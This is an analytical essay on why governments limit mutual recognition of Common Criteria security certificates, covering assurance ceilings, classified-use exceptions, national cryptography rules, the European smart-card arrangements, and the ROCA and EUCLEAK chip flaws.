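Vendors and buyers complained about the price of evaluation from early on. A press report from about 2006 said an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years, compared with $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for simpler products such as switches. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin. Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten said the products on the list of evaluated products were not the latest versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed.

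Larsen and colleagues recorded 14 complaints that evaluations cost too much and nine that they took too long, compared with three comments that the cost was acceptable and three that the time was. In Washington Technology's *Could Common Criteria be better with vendor input?* (2007), Wesley Higaki of the security company Symantec called certification "just a procurement hurdle" that did not help defence customers make their systems more secure. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound but not cost-effective. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) reports a survey in which 43% of participants still found the documentation requirements prohibitive.

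Government staff were also in short supply. According to its slides for the seventh international Common Criteria conference, NIAP planned to keep its programme going with "significantly decreased funding" and to contain the work of its reviewers "within the bounds of Mutual Recognition". The second plan probably meant that reviewers would not spend time on work that other countries would not recognise. If so, the ceiling also limited how much work a scheme had to do, and lowering it would save money.

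The American scheme then changed its approach. In early 2011 the NSA published a paper by Chris Salter proposing that a community of experts write a Protection Profile for each type of technology, including the evaluation methods. The 2012 vision statement largely followed this idea. NIAP (2023) tells vendors that testing against profiles is more predictable, faster and cheaper. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), European profiles state assurance levels that customers can choose from, while American profiles set a fixed minimum for each technology, with no choice of level.

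The CCRA has not identified the two nations that objected in 2012, so it is unclear whether they were European. SOG-IS members also had less to lose than others, since they could still recognise deeper evaluations among themselves.

Cost explains why governments wanted a lighter standard evaluation, but it explains less well why they would stop recognising a deep evaluation that somebody had already paid for. Vendors wanted more recognition. Intel (2011) warned that the spread of separate national schemes burdened companies, and Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend* proposed using new Protection Profiles to reduce repeated certification of the same product in different countries. In 2012, atsec objected that the new limit would have the opposite effect for buyers who needed more than EAL2, because their vendors might have to certify the same product several times at the buyers' expense.

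### What a higher level buys

The case for accepting that cost depends partly on whether deeper evaluation makes products more secure. In 2006 the American programme, NIAP, could not show that it did. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly all evaluations found flaws and led to two or three fixes on average, but the programme did not measure its own effectiveness. A vendor could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it.

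Janovsky and colleagues later tried to measure the relationship between assurance and known vulnerabilities from public data. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, extracted the assurance components from the documents with software, and matched product names and versions to the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of them checked 100 sampled certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct. They linked 362 certified products to at least one known vulnerability.

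The study then compared assurance levels with the vulnerabilities disclosed while each certificate was valid, using a rank correlation, which runs from -1 to 1. A negative value here means that higher assurance levels go with fewer or milder vulnerabilities.

| Measure of assurance | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Assurance Level | -0.02 | -0.28 |
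| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | -0.08 | -0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | -0.03 | -0.33 |
| Description of interfaces (ADV_FSP) | -0.06 | -0.24 |

EAL has no statistically significant correlation with the number of vulnerabilities. Products with higher levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average. The researchers call these correlations strong, but they are modest by the usual conventions.

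Even the severity result may not be caused by evaluation. A one-way gateway at EAL7 is much simpler than an operating system at EAL2 and probably attracts fewer researchers looking for flaws. The matching also counts flaws in parts of a product that the vendor left out of the evaluation, and it misses flaws nobody reported to the database.

The biggest gap in this analysis is smart cards. The researchers left them out because they found only two distinct vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates, in a very large group of products. They attribute this to the industry's habit of reporting flaws elsewhere. Yet smart cards and similar chips account for much of the deep evaluation work. An earlier group of researchers found that certificates labelled EAL4+ made up about 40% of the total and came mainly from this field. The study gives little reason to think that an EAL4 firewall will have fewer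 known flaws than an EAL2 one, but it cannot show whether higher levels go with fewer known flaws in the products that Europe treats differently.

### Control over procurement

Governments may also have wanted to decide for themselves what their agencies buy. From July 2002, US federal policy required commercial security products for national security systems, which hold classified information or serve intelligence and certain military purposes, to have passed one of three kinds of evaluation. A certificate under the recognition arrangement was enough. A laboratory in another country could therefore help a product qualify for some of the most sensitive American networks, although GAO's account does not suggest that officials objected to this.

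According to Patel, these systems must now be certified against NIAP's own Protection Profiles before they can be procured. NIAP thus decides what an evaluation has to cover, wherever the laboratory is. This is consistent with a government taking back control, but also with NIAP only wanting quicker and more consistent tests.

If control was the motive, we would expect governments to resist any commitment that lets foreign evaluators settle difficult questions for them. The cPP rules are mixed evidence. Governments help to write the requirements, and the CCRA's summary promises a framework that takes participants' interests into account. But atsec quotes a rule that a certificate claiming a cPP may not include extra security functions or higher assurance requirements, so a government that wants more has to arrange it outside the CCRA. Participants already had other ways to keep control, since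 the arrangement was not binding and let them decline certificates for classified uses.

### Three facts that separate the explanations

The table compares each explanation with the 2014 lowering of the ceiling, the cPP route up to EAL4, and the recognition of smart cards at high assurance levels in Europe. The last column separates what the participants stated from what is only inferred about their motives.

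| Explanation | Lowering in 2014 | cPP route to EAL4 | Smart cards in Europe | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts depend on the evaluator | Fits, but does not explain the timing | Fits well | Fits if the schemes have learned to judge alike | Participants cited comparability as a reason for cPPs |
| Uneven competence | Fits, since the number of issuers grew | Partly fits, since detailed tests help weaker schemes | Fits well | Inferred, though a laboratory expert made the criticism openly |
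| Secrecy | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Inferred |
| Cost and delay | Partly fits | Partly fits | Fits poorly | Documented for the American scheme, inferred for the CCRA |
| Control over procurement | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Inferred |

Secrecy alone fails all three tests as an explanation for the low ceiling. Source code was as confidential in 2000, when participants agreed to recognise EAL4, as it was in 2014. The cPP route can also include source code review, so participants were willing to recognise work on confidential code if other schemes could repeat it. European governments recognise each other's smart-card certificates far above EAL2, even though chip makers guard their designs closely and the attacks that laboratories try on chips are among the most sensitive in the field.

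The smart-card case also counts against the idea that expert judgement prevents recognition. Attacking a chip takes a great deal of judgement, probably more than testing a firewall from a script, yet a small group of governments can apparently trust one another's judgement. In the CCRA, the problem was most likely the combination of verdicts that depended on the evaluator and a growing number of schemes whose evaluators the others did not know well. Verdicts already depended on subjective judgement before 2014, so that alone can't explain why the ceiling fell then. The growth in schemes can help explain the timing, as can the American move to profiles, which came just before the vision statement.

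Concerns about cost and control probably made the change easier to accept. A scheme that was short of reviewers and already moving to Protection Profiles had little reason to defend recognition at EAL4. But if the only aim had been to save money, keeping a route to EAL4 would have made little sense, and a government that cared only about control would have been unlikely to agree to joint requirements it could not extend.

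Telling uneven competence from honest disagreement would take an experiment. Several schemes could separately evaluate the same product at the same level and compare the flaws they found. If the experienced schemes agreed and the newer ones missed flaws, the remedy would be training and stricter shadowing. If the experienced schemes also differed from one another, even a small group of experts would have reason to doubt each other's certificates. The vendor would have to let the schemes share their findings, and the nondisclosure agreements that GAO described in 2006 suggest that this permission would be hard to get.

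## Evaluations that remained national: classified uses, cryptography and secret reports

The assurance ceiling is one of four limits on recognition under the CCRA. The other three have little to do with how thoroughly a laboratory evaluated the product, so two governments could agree completely on how to test it and one might still refuse the other's certificate. Article 3 lets a state decline a certificate at any assurance level if the product will protect classified information. A footnote to Annex I of the 2014 text excludes products whose certification report is wholly or partly secret. The Common Criteria standard also leaves some subjects to each national scheme, above all the strength of cryptographic algorithms.

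Each of these limits applies under a different condition, and many products meet only one. The limits therefore do not form a single rule that governments share easy evaluations and keep difficult ones national. Equipment that protects state secrets, however, often combines a deep evaluation, a secret design and a special cipher.

### The classified-use exception

Article 3 of the 2000 CCRA text lets a participant decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law or regulation. In particular, if a buyer is considering a product for an application involving classified information, the participant may decline the certificate "in respect of that application only".

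The exception therefore applies to a purchase, not a product. If a defence ministry buys the same router for its secret network and its press office, it can refuse the foreign certificate for the secret network and order a new evaluation, but it should still recognise the certificate for the press office. Article 3 also doesn't mention any assurance level, so the ministry can refuse an EAL1 certificate as freely as an EAL4 one, and it doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the product.

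The exception for classified information does not depend on an assurance ceiling. The older European agreement, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (1999), commits members to recognise certificates and sets no maximum level in its article on scope, yet it contains the exception in almost the same words as the CCRA.

Neither text gives a reason. A likely one is that the state that owns the secrets bears the whole loss if the product fails, while the foreign certification body bears almost none of it. Officials also have to decide whether to let the product operate in its full environment, including the non-IT parts. The opening part of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), distinguishes this decision, called accreditation, from evaluation. Accreditation is outside the standard's scope, and an evaluation is only one input to it.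 For a secret network, the accreditor also has to consider guards, cleared staff and who might want to break in, which a laboratory abroad cannot judge.

### Reports that the public cannot read

The exclusion of secret reports works differently, because it removes the product from recognition altogether, whoever buys it and for whatever use. The 2000 text lacked the footnote found in the 2014 text, but its definitions came close to the same result. Its glossary defined both the certificate and the certification report as public documents, and its Annex I advised certification bodies to keep protected information out of the report. A certification body that issued a secret report in 2001 would already have had trouble fitting it into the arrangement, so the 2014 footnote probably only made the exclusion explicit.

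The rule makes sense, since a foreign government that can't read the report knows only that a certificate exists. The 2000 text does include rules for handling confidential papers, with a special marking and double envelopes, but they mainly serve the assessment of certification bodies. Participants could have agreed to exchange secret reports as well, but thirteen countries, and later more than thirty, would have been a large group to share reports that a government considers too sensitive to publish.

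Commercial confidentiality does not trigger this exclusion. Under the 2000 text, the vendor's Security Target had to accompany the report, but the vendor could first remove or paraphrase proprietary details. The laboratory's technical report could contain protected information, including exploitable flaws the evaluators found. So a product with trade secrets, confidential source code and an unpublished technical report can still qualify, as the genugate firewall does, provided the certification body can write a public account of the result. Applying the same rule to AI models would exclude any test whose findings a government could not publish even in summary.

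### What the standard leaves out of cryptography

Encryption is a central function of many certified products, but the standard has no criteria for judging the inherent quality of an encryption algorithm. According to the introduction to Common Criteria, the national scheme must provide for an independent assessment of the mathematics if one is needed. An evaluator can check that a router encrypts its traffic with the algorithm named in the Security Target and handles keys as claimed, but these checks do not show whether a skilled mathematician could break the algorithm. Intelligence agencies may know more about an algorithm's weaknesses than they publish.

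National schemes have handled cryptography in different ways. Sinitski (2015) compared three of them in slides for a conference on cryptographic modules. The American scheme relied on the government's validation programmes for algorithms or for whole cryptographic modules. The Canadian scheme called for module validation for a product's core functions and accepted algorithm validation for the rest, while the German scheme used a list of approved algorithms. Two certificates with the same EAL could therefore reflect different national views of which ciphers were good enough.

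The American rules have since become stricter. The NSA maintains a list of algorithms for national security systems, the Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) suite. As the evaluation company atsec explains in *What NIAP's Latest CAVP Mapping Means for CNSA Compliance*, NIAP now enforces this suite through its table of permitted algorithms in every American evaluation under the 2022 edition of the standard. The table overrides Protection Profiles, including the collaborative ones (cPPs) that participants wrote together. A cPP may allow AES-128, a cipher with a 128-bit key, but a vendor evaluated in the United States cannot select it unless NIAP's table also allows it.

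A vendor whose product is evaluated abroad can still choose other algorithms that the profile permits. But NIAP adds a product to the American list of compliant products only after checking that it has a mode that uses only CNSA algorithms and that the manual explains how to switch it on. A product whose foreign certificate under a cPP qualifies for full recognition under the CCRA can therefore still be left off the list from which American security agencies buy.

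The gap may widen as governments prepare for quantum computers, which could break much of today's public-key encryption. The next version of the suite, CNSA 2.0, contains algorithms designed to resist them. According to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to Be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, NIAP will refuse new evaluations of non-compliant products from January 2028 and stop listing such products a year later. A country with a slower timetable could continue certifying products that NIAP no longer lists.

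### Three purchases

Three imaginary purchases show how the limits come apart.

| Limit | EAL2 router for a secret network | EAL6 chip for a bank's cards | Cipher device with a classified design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance ceiling | No effect | Other participants recognise only EAL2 | Irrelevant if the report is secret |
| Classified-use exception | The buyer's government may decline the certificate for this network | No effect | Applies if the device will protect classified information |
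| Secret report | No effect | No effect | Excludes the device if any part of the report is secret |
| Strength of algorithms | The buyer's government applies its own rules | The issuing scheme's rules apply, and the bank can add its own | A national authority has to judge the cipher |

Although the router needs only a light evaluation, the kind that the CCRA handles best, a government can still require more laboratory testing. Raising the ceiling to EAL7 would make no difference to this buyer.

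The bank's chip will not be used for state secrets and its report is public, but other CCRA governments have undertaken to recognise only the EAL2 part of its evaluation. This may matter little to the bank in practice, because the arrangement covers only recognition by governments, and a private buyer can rely on the whole EAL6 evaluation if it trusts the laboratory. European governments also recognise each other's high-level evaluations of such chips.

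If the certification body cannot describe the cipher device's design in a public report, the device falls outside the arrangement even at EAL1, the lowest assurance level, and even if the customer wants it only for unclassified payroll data. The device may also use a secret algorithm, and the standard has no criteria for judging an algorithm's strength, which is the most important question about it. A government authority has to examine the cipher instead, and very few authorities have both the mathematicians and the permission to see it.

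### How the United States approves products

American policy treats national security systems as a single class, which includes systems whose data may not be classified, such as weapons systems. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), CNSSP 11, a February 2025 policy, requires agencies to choose commercial products for these systems from NIAP's Product Compliant List. In 2002, a certificate under the recognition arrangement was enough.

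This policy reaches further than the specific part of Article 3, which covers only classified information. An American agency that rejected a foreign certificate for an unclassified weapons system would have to rely on the general part, which covers conflicts with national law or regulation. Since the arrangement is not binding, the difference may never have mattered.

A product evaluated by a foreign laboratory can still get onto the list if it meets the American conditions. But being listed is only the entry requirement for using a commercial product to protect classified information, which the NSA handles through its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme. The programme uses two independent layers of commercial encryption, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

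NSA's *CSfC Components List* sets out how a vendor gets a product approved for this purpose:

1. The vendor builds the product to a US-approved Protection Profile. For some technologies the NSA insists on options that the profile leaves to the vendor.
2. An American or foreign laboratory evaluates the product, and NIAP adds it to the Product Compliant List.
3. The vendor signs a memorandum of agreement with the NSA, in which it promises to fix vulnerabilities promptly.
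4. The NSA decides on the individual product. It weighs the vendor's record of fixing flaws, the supply chain, foreign ownership or influence, the proposed uses and anything else it knows.

Customers then have to combine approved products according to a published design. One such design, described in NSA's *Capability Packages*, dates from January 2025 and covers classified Wi-Fi inside controlled buildings.

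A Common Criteria evaluation does not cover most of what the NSA considers in its own decision. A laboratory in Madrid can test whether a phone encrypts its storage properly, but the US government has to judge whether the phone's owner is a concern. That decision would remain national even if countries agreed completely on testing.

To keep the two layers independent, the NSA used to require products from different manufacturers. It now accepts a single manufacturer if the two code bases differ significantly. The manufacturer must document the cryptographic libraries, hardware and development teams behind each product, and show that the supply chain is no riskier than with two manufacturers. Samsung has approval to pair the built-in encryption of its Android 16 phones with its separate Knox file encryption. Each product has its own certificate, but no certificate covers their independence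 from each other.

This programme does use foreign testing. Teron Labs, an Australian laboratory, evaluated several products on the NSA's list, including Juniper's SRX1600 firewall and a VPN client from the American defence company Northrop Grumman. The United States kept the final decision but accepted much of the evidence from abroad.

Equipment built for the government follows a different route. According to the NSTISSC's *NSTISSP 11 Fact Sheet*, which summarises the committee's own 2002 policy, the NSA had to evaluate such products, or approve the procedures under which others evaluated them, before agencies could use them on systems with national security information. The storage company Ampex's guide *CNSSP-11* describes a similar separate route under the 2025 policy. A widely used federal security control, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, requires an NSA-approved solution whenever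 classified information crosses a network with a lower classification. The requirement again depends on how the product is used, and the control sets no EAL.

The NSA's testing of products above EAL4, which GAO described in 2006, was part of the Common Criteria scheme. It was separate from approval for classified use, which a product could need at any assurance level. Nine commercial laboratories now do the American evaluations instead, and NIAP's officials review the results. The NSA runs NIAP and so oversees every American evaluation.

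### A national list that failed

A country can still make a poor certification decision when it decides for itself. In February 2024, NIAP certified two products from the American company Ivanti: a VPN that gives staff remote access to their employer's network and a system that controls which devices can join a network. The DoD Office of Inspector General later reconstructed the sequence of events.

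The laboratory had searched public records for known flaws in early October 2023 and finished its reports on 15 December. On 10 January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two serious vulnerabilities that nobody had known how to defend against. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive to civilian agencies on 19 January, and the NSA issued its own on 29 January. The public version of the inspector general's report blacks out what the NSA ordered. After hearing from NIAP, the laboratory searched again on 6 February and did limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed. Two days later Ivanti disclosed a fifth vulnerability and began to replace the patches because attackers had found ways around them.

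NIAP certified both products on 23 February. Its officials told the auditors that they had not known about the fifth vulnerability or the replacement patches. NIAP's policy ruled out certifying products with known vulnerabilities, but its procedures did not require officials to search for flaws disclosed after the laboratory's last search, or to check whether any directive prohibited the product.

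The inspector general also criticised the testing requirements. A vendor whose device is both a network device and a VPN can have only one of these functions evaluated. NIAP did not require tests of a product's core features, and its list did not make clear which features the laboratory had tested. An agency that chose from the list, as the policy required, could end up running an untested function on a secret network. The auditors told NIAP about the additional vulnerabilities in May 2024. Both products were still on the list at the end of July 2025, and NSA officials said that no policy allowed them to remove a product for this reason.

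One agency thus issued an emergency directive about two products and certified them less than four weeks later through a scheme it manages. A foreign certificate would have had the same weakness, since it also describes one version at one time. In January the NSA had current information, and its separate approval process for classified solutions at least gives it an opportunity to use such information.

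### Britain, Germany and France

Other large certifying countries also separate certification from approval for protecting secrets, often within one agency. In Germany the BSI issues Common Criteria certificates and, through a separate procedure called *Zulassung*, approves products for classified information up to a stated level. A government user who needs the product normally requests the approval. The genugate certificate would not by itself let a German ministry use the firewall to protect secrets, although evidence from such an evaluation can save work in the approval procedure. Since the BSI does not accept even its own certificate as sufficient for classified use, its reluctance to accept a foreign one need not reflect distrust of foreign laboratories.

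France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issues Common Criteria certificates. It can also "qualify" a product, which amounts to recommending it for government use and takes account of trust in the supplier. Products that protect classified information need a separate ANSSI approval, the *agrément*.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 but continued to evaluate cryptographic products for the British government. It has long worked with companies on such products through a service known as CAPS. Other countries would have recognised the Common Criteria certificates but not these evaluations. Britain could rely on foreign certification bodies for commercial products, but no foreign body could take over the protection of British secrets unless Britain separately agreed to it.

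### Second evaluation in the EU and NATO

Governments do make separate agreements to recognise each other's evaluations. The preamble to the CCRA text of 2000 expects that states will buy and certify some sensitive government systems under other bilateral or multilateral agreements. It says that the CCRA does not affect these agreements and that the exceptions in Article 3 do not apply to them. Two allies can therefore agree to accept each other's evaluations at any level, even for classified use, without breaking their commitments to the other participants.

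The European Union has to solve this problem because its member states share classified documents and need equipment that all of them trust. Under the Council's security rules, Decision 2013/488/EU, the responsible authority in one member state evaluates and approves a cryptographic product. An "appropriately qualified authority" in another member state that had no part in designing or making the product then carries out a second evaluation. The detail of this evaluation depends on the highest classification that the product will protect. If the result is good, the Council's Security Committee, on which the member states sit, recommends approval. The Council itself approves products for information classified EU SECRET and above, and its Secretary-General approves them for the two lower levels. Within its national systems, a member state may also use products approved only by its own authority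 for those lower levels.

Like the EU, NATO divides approval by classification level. Its Military Committee approves cryptographic equipment for NATO SECRET and above, relying on its own evaluation agency, SECAN. The producing country normally evaluates the equipment first. For lower classifications, approval by a member's national authority can be enough. The main difference from the EU is that a common agency does the second evaluation, so NATO does not have to find another member that is both qualified and uninvolved.

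Under recognition, a government accepts verdicts on products it has never seen. A second evaluation is close to the opposite, because the second evaluator receives the product and its design evidence, forms its own opinion and can reject what the first authority approved. It may also have different specialists and know about different attacks, so it may find a flaw that the first authority missed. A government that relies on recognition has almost no chance of finding such a flaw.

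The second evaluation requires one state to show another how its cipher equipment works. This is uncomfortable because the design is secret, which is also why a public certification report is impossible. Disclosure is probably easier to accept because only one other authority has to see the design, under secrecy rules that both states already follow. The second evaluation also takes time from a small number of specialists, so it could hardly have replaced recognition for the thousands of commercial products that the CCRA covers.

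The procedure also depends on trust. Once two states have examined a cipher device, the other EU members rely on their evaluations, much as a certificate-consuming country relies on an issuer under the CCRA. They can question the evaluations in the Security Committee, but most of them will not examine the device themselves. They accept foreign evaluations of equipment that protects state secrets, on condition that two authorities carry them out and that the second was not involved in making the product.

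## SOG-IS and the EU scheme: recognition at higher levels for a few technologies

Under the European agreement SOG-IS, several EU member states accept a single foreign authority's verdict on commercial security chips at levels up to EAL7, although member states want two authorities to examine a cipher device before it protects their shared secrets. A German passport office can therefore rely on the whole Spanish evaluation of the MK Lotus chip, while a Canadian one can rely only on the EAL2 part.

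### Three versions of one agreement

The first version of the agreement covered only ITSEC, a set of European criteria that came before the Common Criteria, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | March 1998 | 1999 | April 2010 |
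| Criteria | ITSEC | ITSEC and Common Criteria | ITSEC and Common Criteria |
| First signatories | 11 countries | 10 countries | 8 countries |
| Common Criteria recognition | None | Up to EAL7 | Up to EAL4, and up to EAL7 in technical domains |
| Recognised issuers of Common Criteria certificates | None | Germany, France, United Kingdom; Netherlands from 2009 | The same four and Spain at the start |

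Under the scope article of the 1999 text, members must recognise certificates at any level from any qualifying certification body, but very few bodies qualified. For almost ten years, the ten signatory countries undertook to accept only German, French and British certificates.

The SOG-IS text of 1999 also allowed members to punish one another. Two thirds of the Management Committee could expel a member for flouting its obligations, or remove a certification body's status if it failed a compliance check. A company with a complaint against a member could ask for conciliation. The 2010 version does not allow expulsion, as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, noted in *Transitioning Existing Certification Schemes to the Emerging EU Certification Framework* (2019). Participants who lose confidence in an issuer can agree to stop recognising its certificates, but by November 2019 they had never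 done so.

In 2010 the SOG-IS participants set a general ceiling of EAL4. Above that level they recognise certificates only in technical domains, which are types of technology that have their own shared evaluation rules, such as smart cards. This lowered the ceiling for firewalls and operating systems from EAL7 to EAL4, four years before the CCRA lowered its own.

The 2010 text does not explain the cut. One plausible reason is that more countries were becoming issuers. The Dutch body had qualified in 2009, Spain joined with the new version, Italy followed in December 2010, and Sweden and Norway in May 2013. Under the 1999 rules, each of them would have gained recognition up to EAL7 for every kind of product as soon as it qualified. The new structure let the older issuers admit them at EAL4 and ask for more proof before recognising higher levels.

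The agreement is open only to government bodies from the EU and from EFTA, a trade association that includes Norway and Switzerland. The United States, Canada and Japan therefore cannot join, however good their laboratories are. By 2019 there were 17 participants, but most of the newer ones accept certificates and do not issue them. It also excludes purely commercial certification bodies, because the agreement "requires mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations".

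The participants admit in the 2010 preamble that even the most carefully written criteria cannot cover every eventuality and that evaluators will often need expert judgement. They plan to build trust in each other's judgement. Under the CCRA, governments that want recognition above EAL2 must instead write tests that any scheme could reproduce.

### What makes a technical domain

The first domain, and the only one in 2010, was "smart cards and similar devices". Annex L of the SOG-IS text distinguishes them on the grounds that much of their security depends on hardware, they often contain secret keys, and an attacker can usually get hold of one. A thief with a stolen bank card can take it to a laboratory, strip the chip, measure its power consumption while it computes, and fire a laser at it to cause errors, whereas someone attacking a ministry's firewall normally has to come in over the network.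 The chip therefore needs its own defences against physical attack, and evaluators need expensive equipment to test them.

These products are also built in layers. One company makes the chip, another writes the operating system, and a third adds the passport or payment application. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory that tests the finished card uses the earlier evaluation of the chip instead of repeating it. The laboratory that evaluated the chip provides a shortened report for this purpose.

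The participants later added a second domain, "hardware devices with security boxes". It covers equipment in a tamper-resistant casing, such as payment terminals, smart meters and the units that record lorry drivers' hours. Germany's BSI said in 2014 that this domain was still being set up, and ENISA listed it as complete in 2019. ANSSI's *International Agreements* names five certification bodies that qualified for smart cards, those of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom.

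A domain needs its own rules because the general ones are incomplete at higher levels. The Common Criteria's companion methodology tells evaluators how to do each task, but according to ENISA it does not cover design analysis, testing and vulnerability analysis above EAL5. The SOG-IS participants filled this gap through the Joint Interpretation Working Group, a committee of certification bodies, and its specialist subgroups, one of which deals only with attacks on hardware.

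The group's two most important documents cover attacks on smart cards. One is public and explains how to score an attack. It assigns points for the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge the attack takes, and scores working it out separately from repeating it. A chip earns the top grade, AVA_VAN.5, if no attack below a set score succeeds. The other document, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*, describes the attacks themselves and is unpublished. The participants share it with licensed laboratories, members of the subgroups, companies with a product under evaluation, and issuers that use certificates when approving cards.

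The BSI explains that the European working group can also submit its documents to the CCRA, which then gives them the status of supporting documents. ENISA found that all the CCRA's supporting documents on this domain had come from that group. Laboratories in Korea and Canada can therefore use the same public scoring rules as those in France, yet CCRA participants still recognise a smart-card certificate only at EAL2. Common documents were evidently not enough for recognition at higher levels. The Europeans also have the restricted list of attacks and closely examine whether each laboratory can carry them out.

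### The extra proof for high-level status

A European certification body must first qualify as an ordinary issuer, through much the same shadow certification that the CCRA used in 2000, with at least one product at EAL4. It must then qualify for a technical domain under the procedure in Annex G.5 of the 2010 agreement.

1. The certification body must have held its ordinary status for more than a year and have issued at least three recognised certificates.
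2. It applies in writing, names the domains and levels it wants, and agrees to pay the assessors' costs if they ask.
3. Experts from other countries shadow its work in each domain, at the higher levels.
4. The Management Committee can order an audit on site, in which experts visit the laboratories and question the staff.
5. The committee can also pick products and ask the applicant to look for vulnerabilities in them using the shared attack methods. At least two participants assess the result.
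6. The committee accepts the applicant, rejects it, or accepts it for fewer domains or a lower level than it wanted.

Acceptance requires a unanimous vote, and an abstention counts against the applicant. The assessors should come from bodies that already hold the status for the same domain, so a smart-card laboratory is normally judged by people with expertise in that technology.

This goes much further than the CCRA's procedure, in which the visiting team is told not to review the laboratory independently. The European experts can watch the laboratory attack a chip. The annex does not specify which products the committee should choose, but the committee could pick one with weaknesses that its own experts already know, which would expose a poor laboratory. The audit and the trial analysis are optional, however, because the annex requires the committee to assess the laboratories' skill in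 vulnerability analysis but lets it decide how.

The French, German, British and Dutch bodies did not go through any of this in 2010 because the text lists them as already qualified, presumably because the other participants had been recognising their certificates up to EAL7 under the 1999 version. It lists Spain as a candidate. Although Spain was already a recognised issuer at EAL4 in 2010, the BSI has recognised Spanish smart-card certificates above that level only since May 2013.

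Voluntary checks continue every five years after admission, as in the CCRA. To save work, the Europeans reuse CCRA assessments of ordinary issuers and examine only what the CCRA does not cover.

### Why smart cards?

Shared attack methods are the best-documented reason for recognition at higher levels. The agreement makes the restricted list of these methods mandatory for smart-card evaluations. The qualified laboratories and certification bodies must attend the subgroup that maintains the list, and are not paid to do so. Companies may not send people merely to learn. A French certifier who reads a German verdict therefore knows which attacks the German laboratory should have tried, and has probably met some of the people who tried them.

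Another reason is probably that the field is small. A few companies make most security chips, and few laboratories own the equipment to attack them, so the experts can all meet as one group. This is an inference, since the agreement does not mention the size of the industry, but its rule that all qualified laboratories attend the subgroup would hardly work with hundreds of them.

Some of the demand for certificates is documented. ENISA notes that EU legislation makes certain Protection Profiles mandatory, including those for electronic signature devices and for the cards that record lorry drivers' hours. Passport authorities work from common international specifications, and some card issuers accept Common Criteria certificates in their own approval procedures. A chip maker that sells to all these customers gains a lot from a single evaluation. But it is again an inference that this demand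 led governments to recognise certificates up to EAL7, or that banks pushed for it.

Composite evaluation may have mattered just as much. Suppose a French company builds a passport on a chip with a German certificate. If France recognised the chip only at EAL4, the French laboratory would have to run its own attacks on the chip before it could evaluate the passport at EAL5. Lack of recognition therefore adds costs to nearly every project for a layered product, but rarely to firewall projects.

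### Two flaws that the laboratories missed

This trust may be misplaced. If a few laboratories use the same methods and accept each other's results, they may also miss the same flaws, and a single mistake will then spread to every participating country. Outside researchers have twice in recent years found serious flaws in certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon.

The first was ROCA, which a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published in October 2017. An RSA key, a common type of encryption key, is built from two large secret prime numbers. Infineon's software generated these primes with a shortcut that left a pattern in the key. Anyone with the public half of the key could see that it was weak and, at common key lengths, calculate the private half without physical access to the card. For a 2,048-bit key, this took about 140 years of processor time, which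 an attacker could rent for tens of thousands of dollars.

The researchers found the flaw in chips dating back to at least 2012, so it had gone unnoticed for five years or more. Some of the affected products had certificates at EAL5 with additions. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017. Estonia had issued roughly 750,000 identity cards with the flaw, but its authorities heard about it from the researchers at the end of August. In November Estonia suspended the cards' electronic functions until their holders updated them. Spain and Slovakia also had to disable keys on identity cards.

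The second flaw, EUCLEAK, was in Infineon's code for another type of digital signature, ECDSA. The French security company NinjaLab published it in September 2024. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and one step of the calculation took longer for some numbers than for others. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation, NinjaLab could work out the secret numbers and from them the private key. It copied the key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely. NinjaLab reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, the two highest grades.

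EUCLEAK is much harder to exploit than ROCA. The attacker has to get hold of the device for some minutes, open it, and use equipment that cost NinjaLab roughly €11,000. Much of the public response came from the manufacturers. Infineon corrected its software. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already replaced Infineon's software with its own in newer keys, but could not update the older ones.

ROCA was a mathematical weakness, so it lies close to the part of cryptography that the Common Criteria deliberately leave out. EUCLEAK is more awkward for the system's defenders, because smart-card laboratories specialise in the kind of measurement it relied on.

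Defenders of certification have several answers. Infineon pointed out that the German authority had certified the ROCA software and that nobody knew of a mathematical weakness at the time. More generally, a certificate describes the past, as *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) argues from an interview with Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University. These answers are fair for attacks that nobody had thought of, but weaker for EUCLEAK, because the faulty code was present during all 80 evaluations.

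Yubico rated EUCLEAK as moderate and stressed that an attacker needs physical possession of the key. This is only a partial defence, because the top grades assume an attacker who has the chip in hand. Janovsky and colleagues found that public data on smart-card flaws are sparse, so nobody outside the system can calculate the failure rate or test the other defence, that two famous flaws in so many products is a good record.

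Governments would probably not have been much safer if they had refused each other's certificates. A separate evaluation in every country would have used similar methods, and 80 evaluations had already missed EUCLEAK. Those evaluations were not independent, however, because laboratories that evaluate a finished card rely on the earlier work on the chip. People with no part in the original evaluations found both flaws, and having such people occasionally attack the lowest layer afresh would do more good than repeating the whole procedure in each country.

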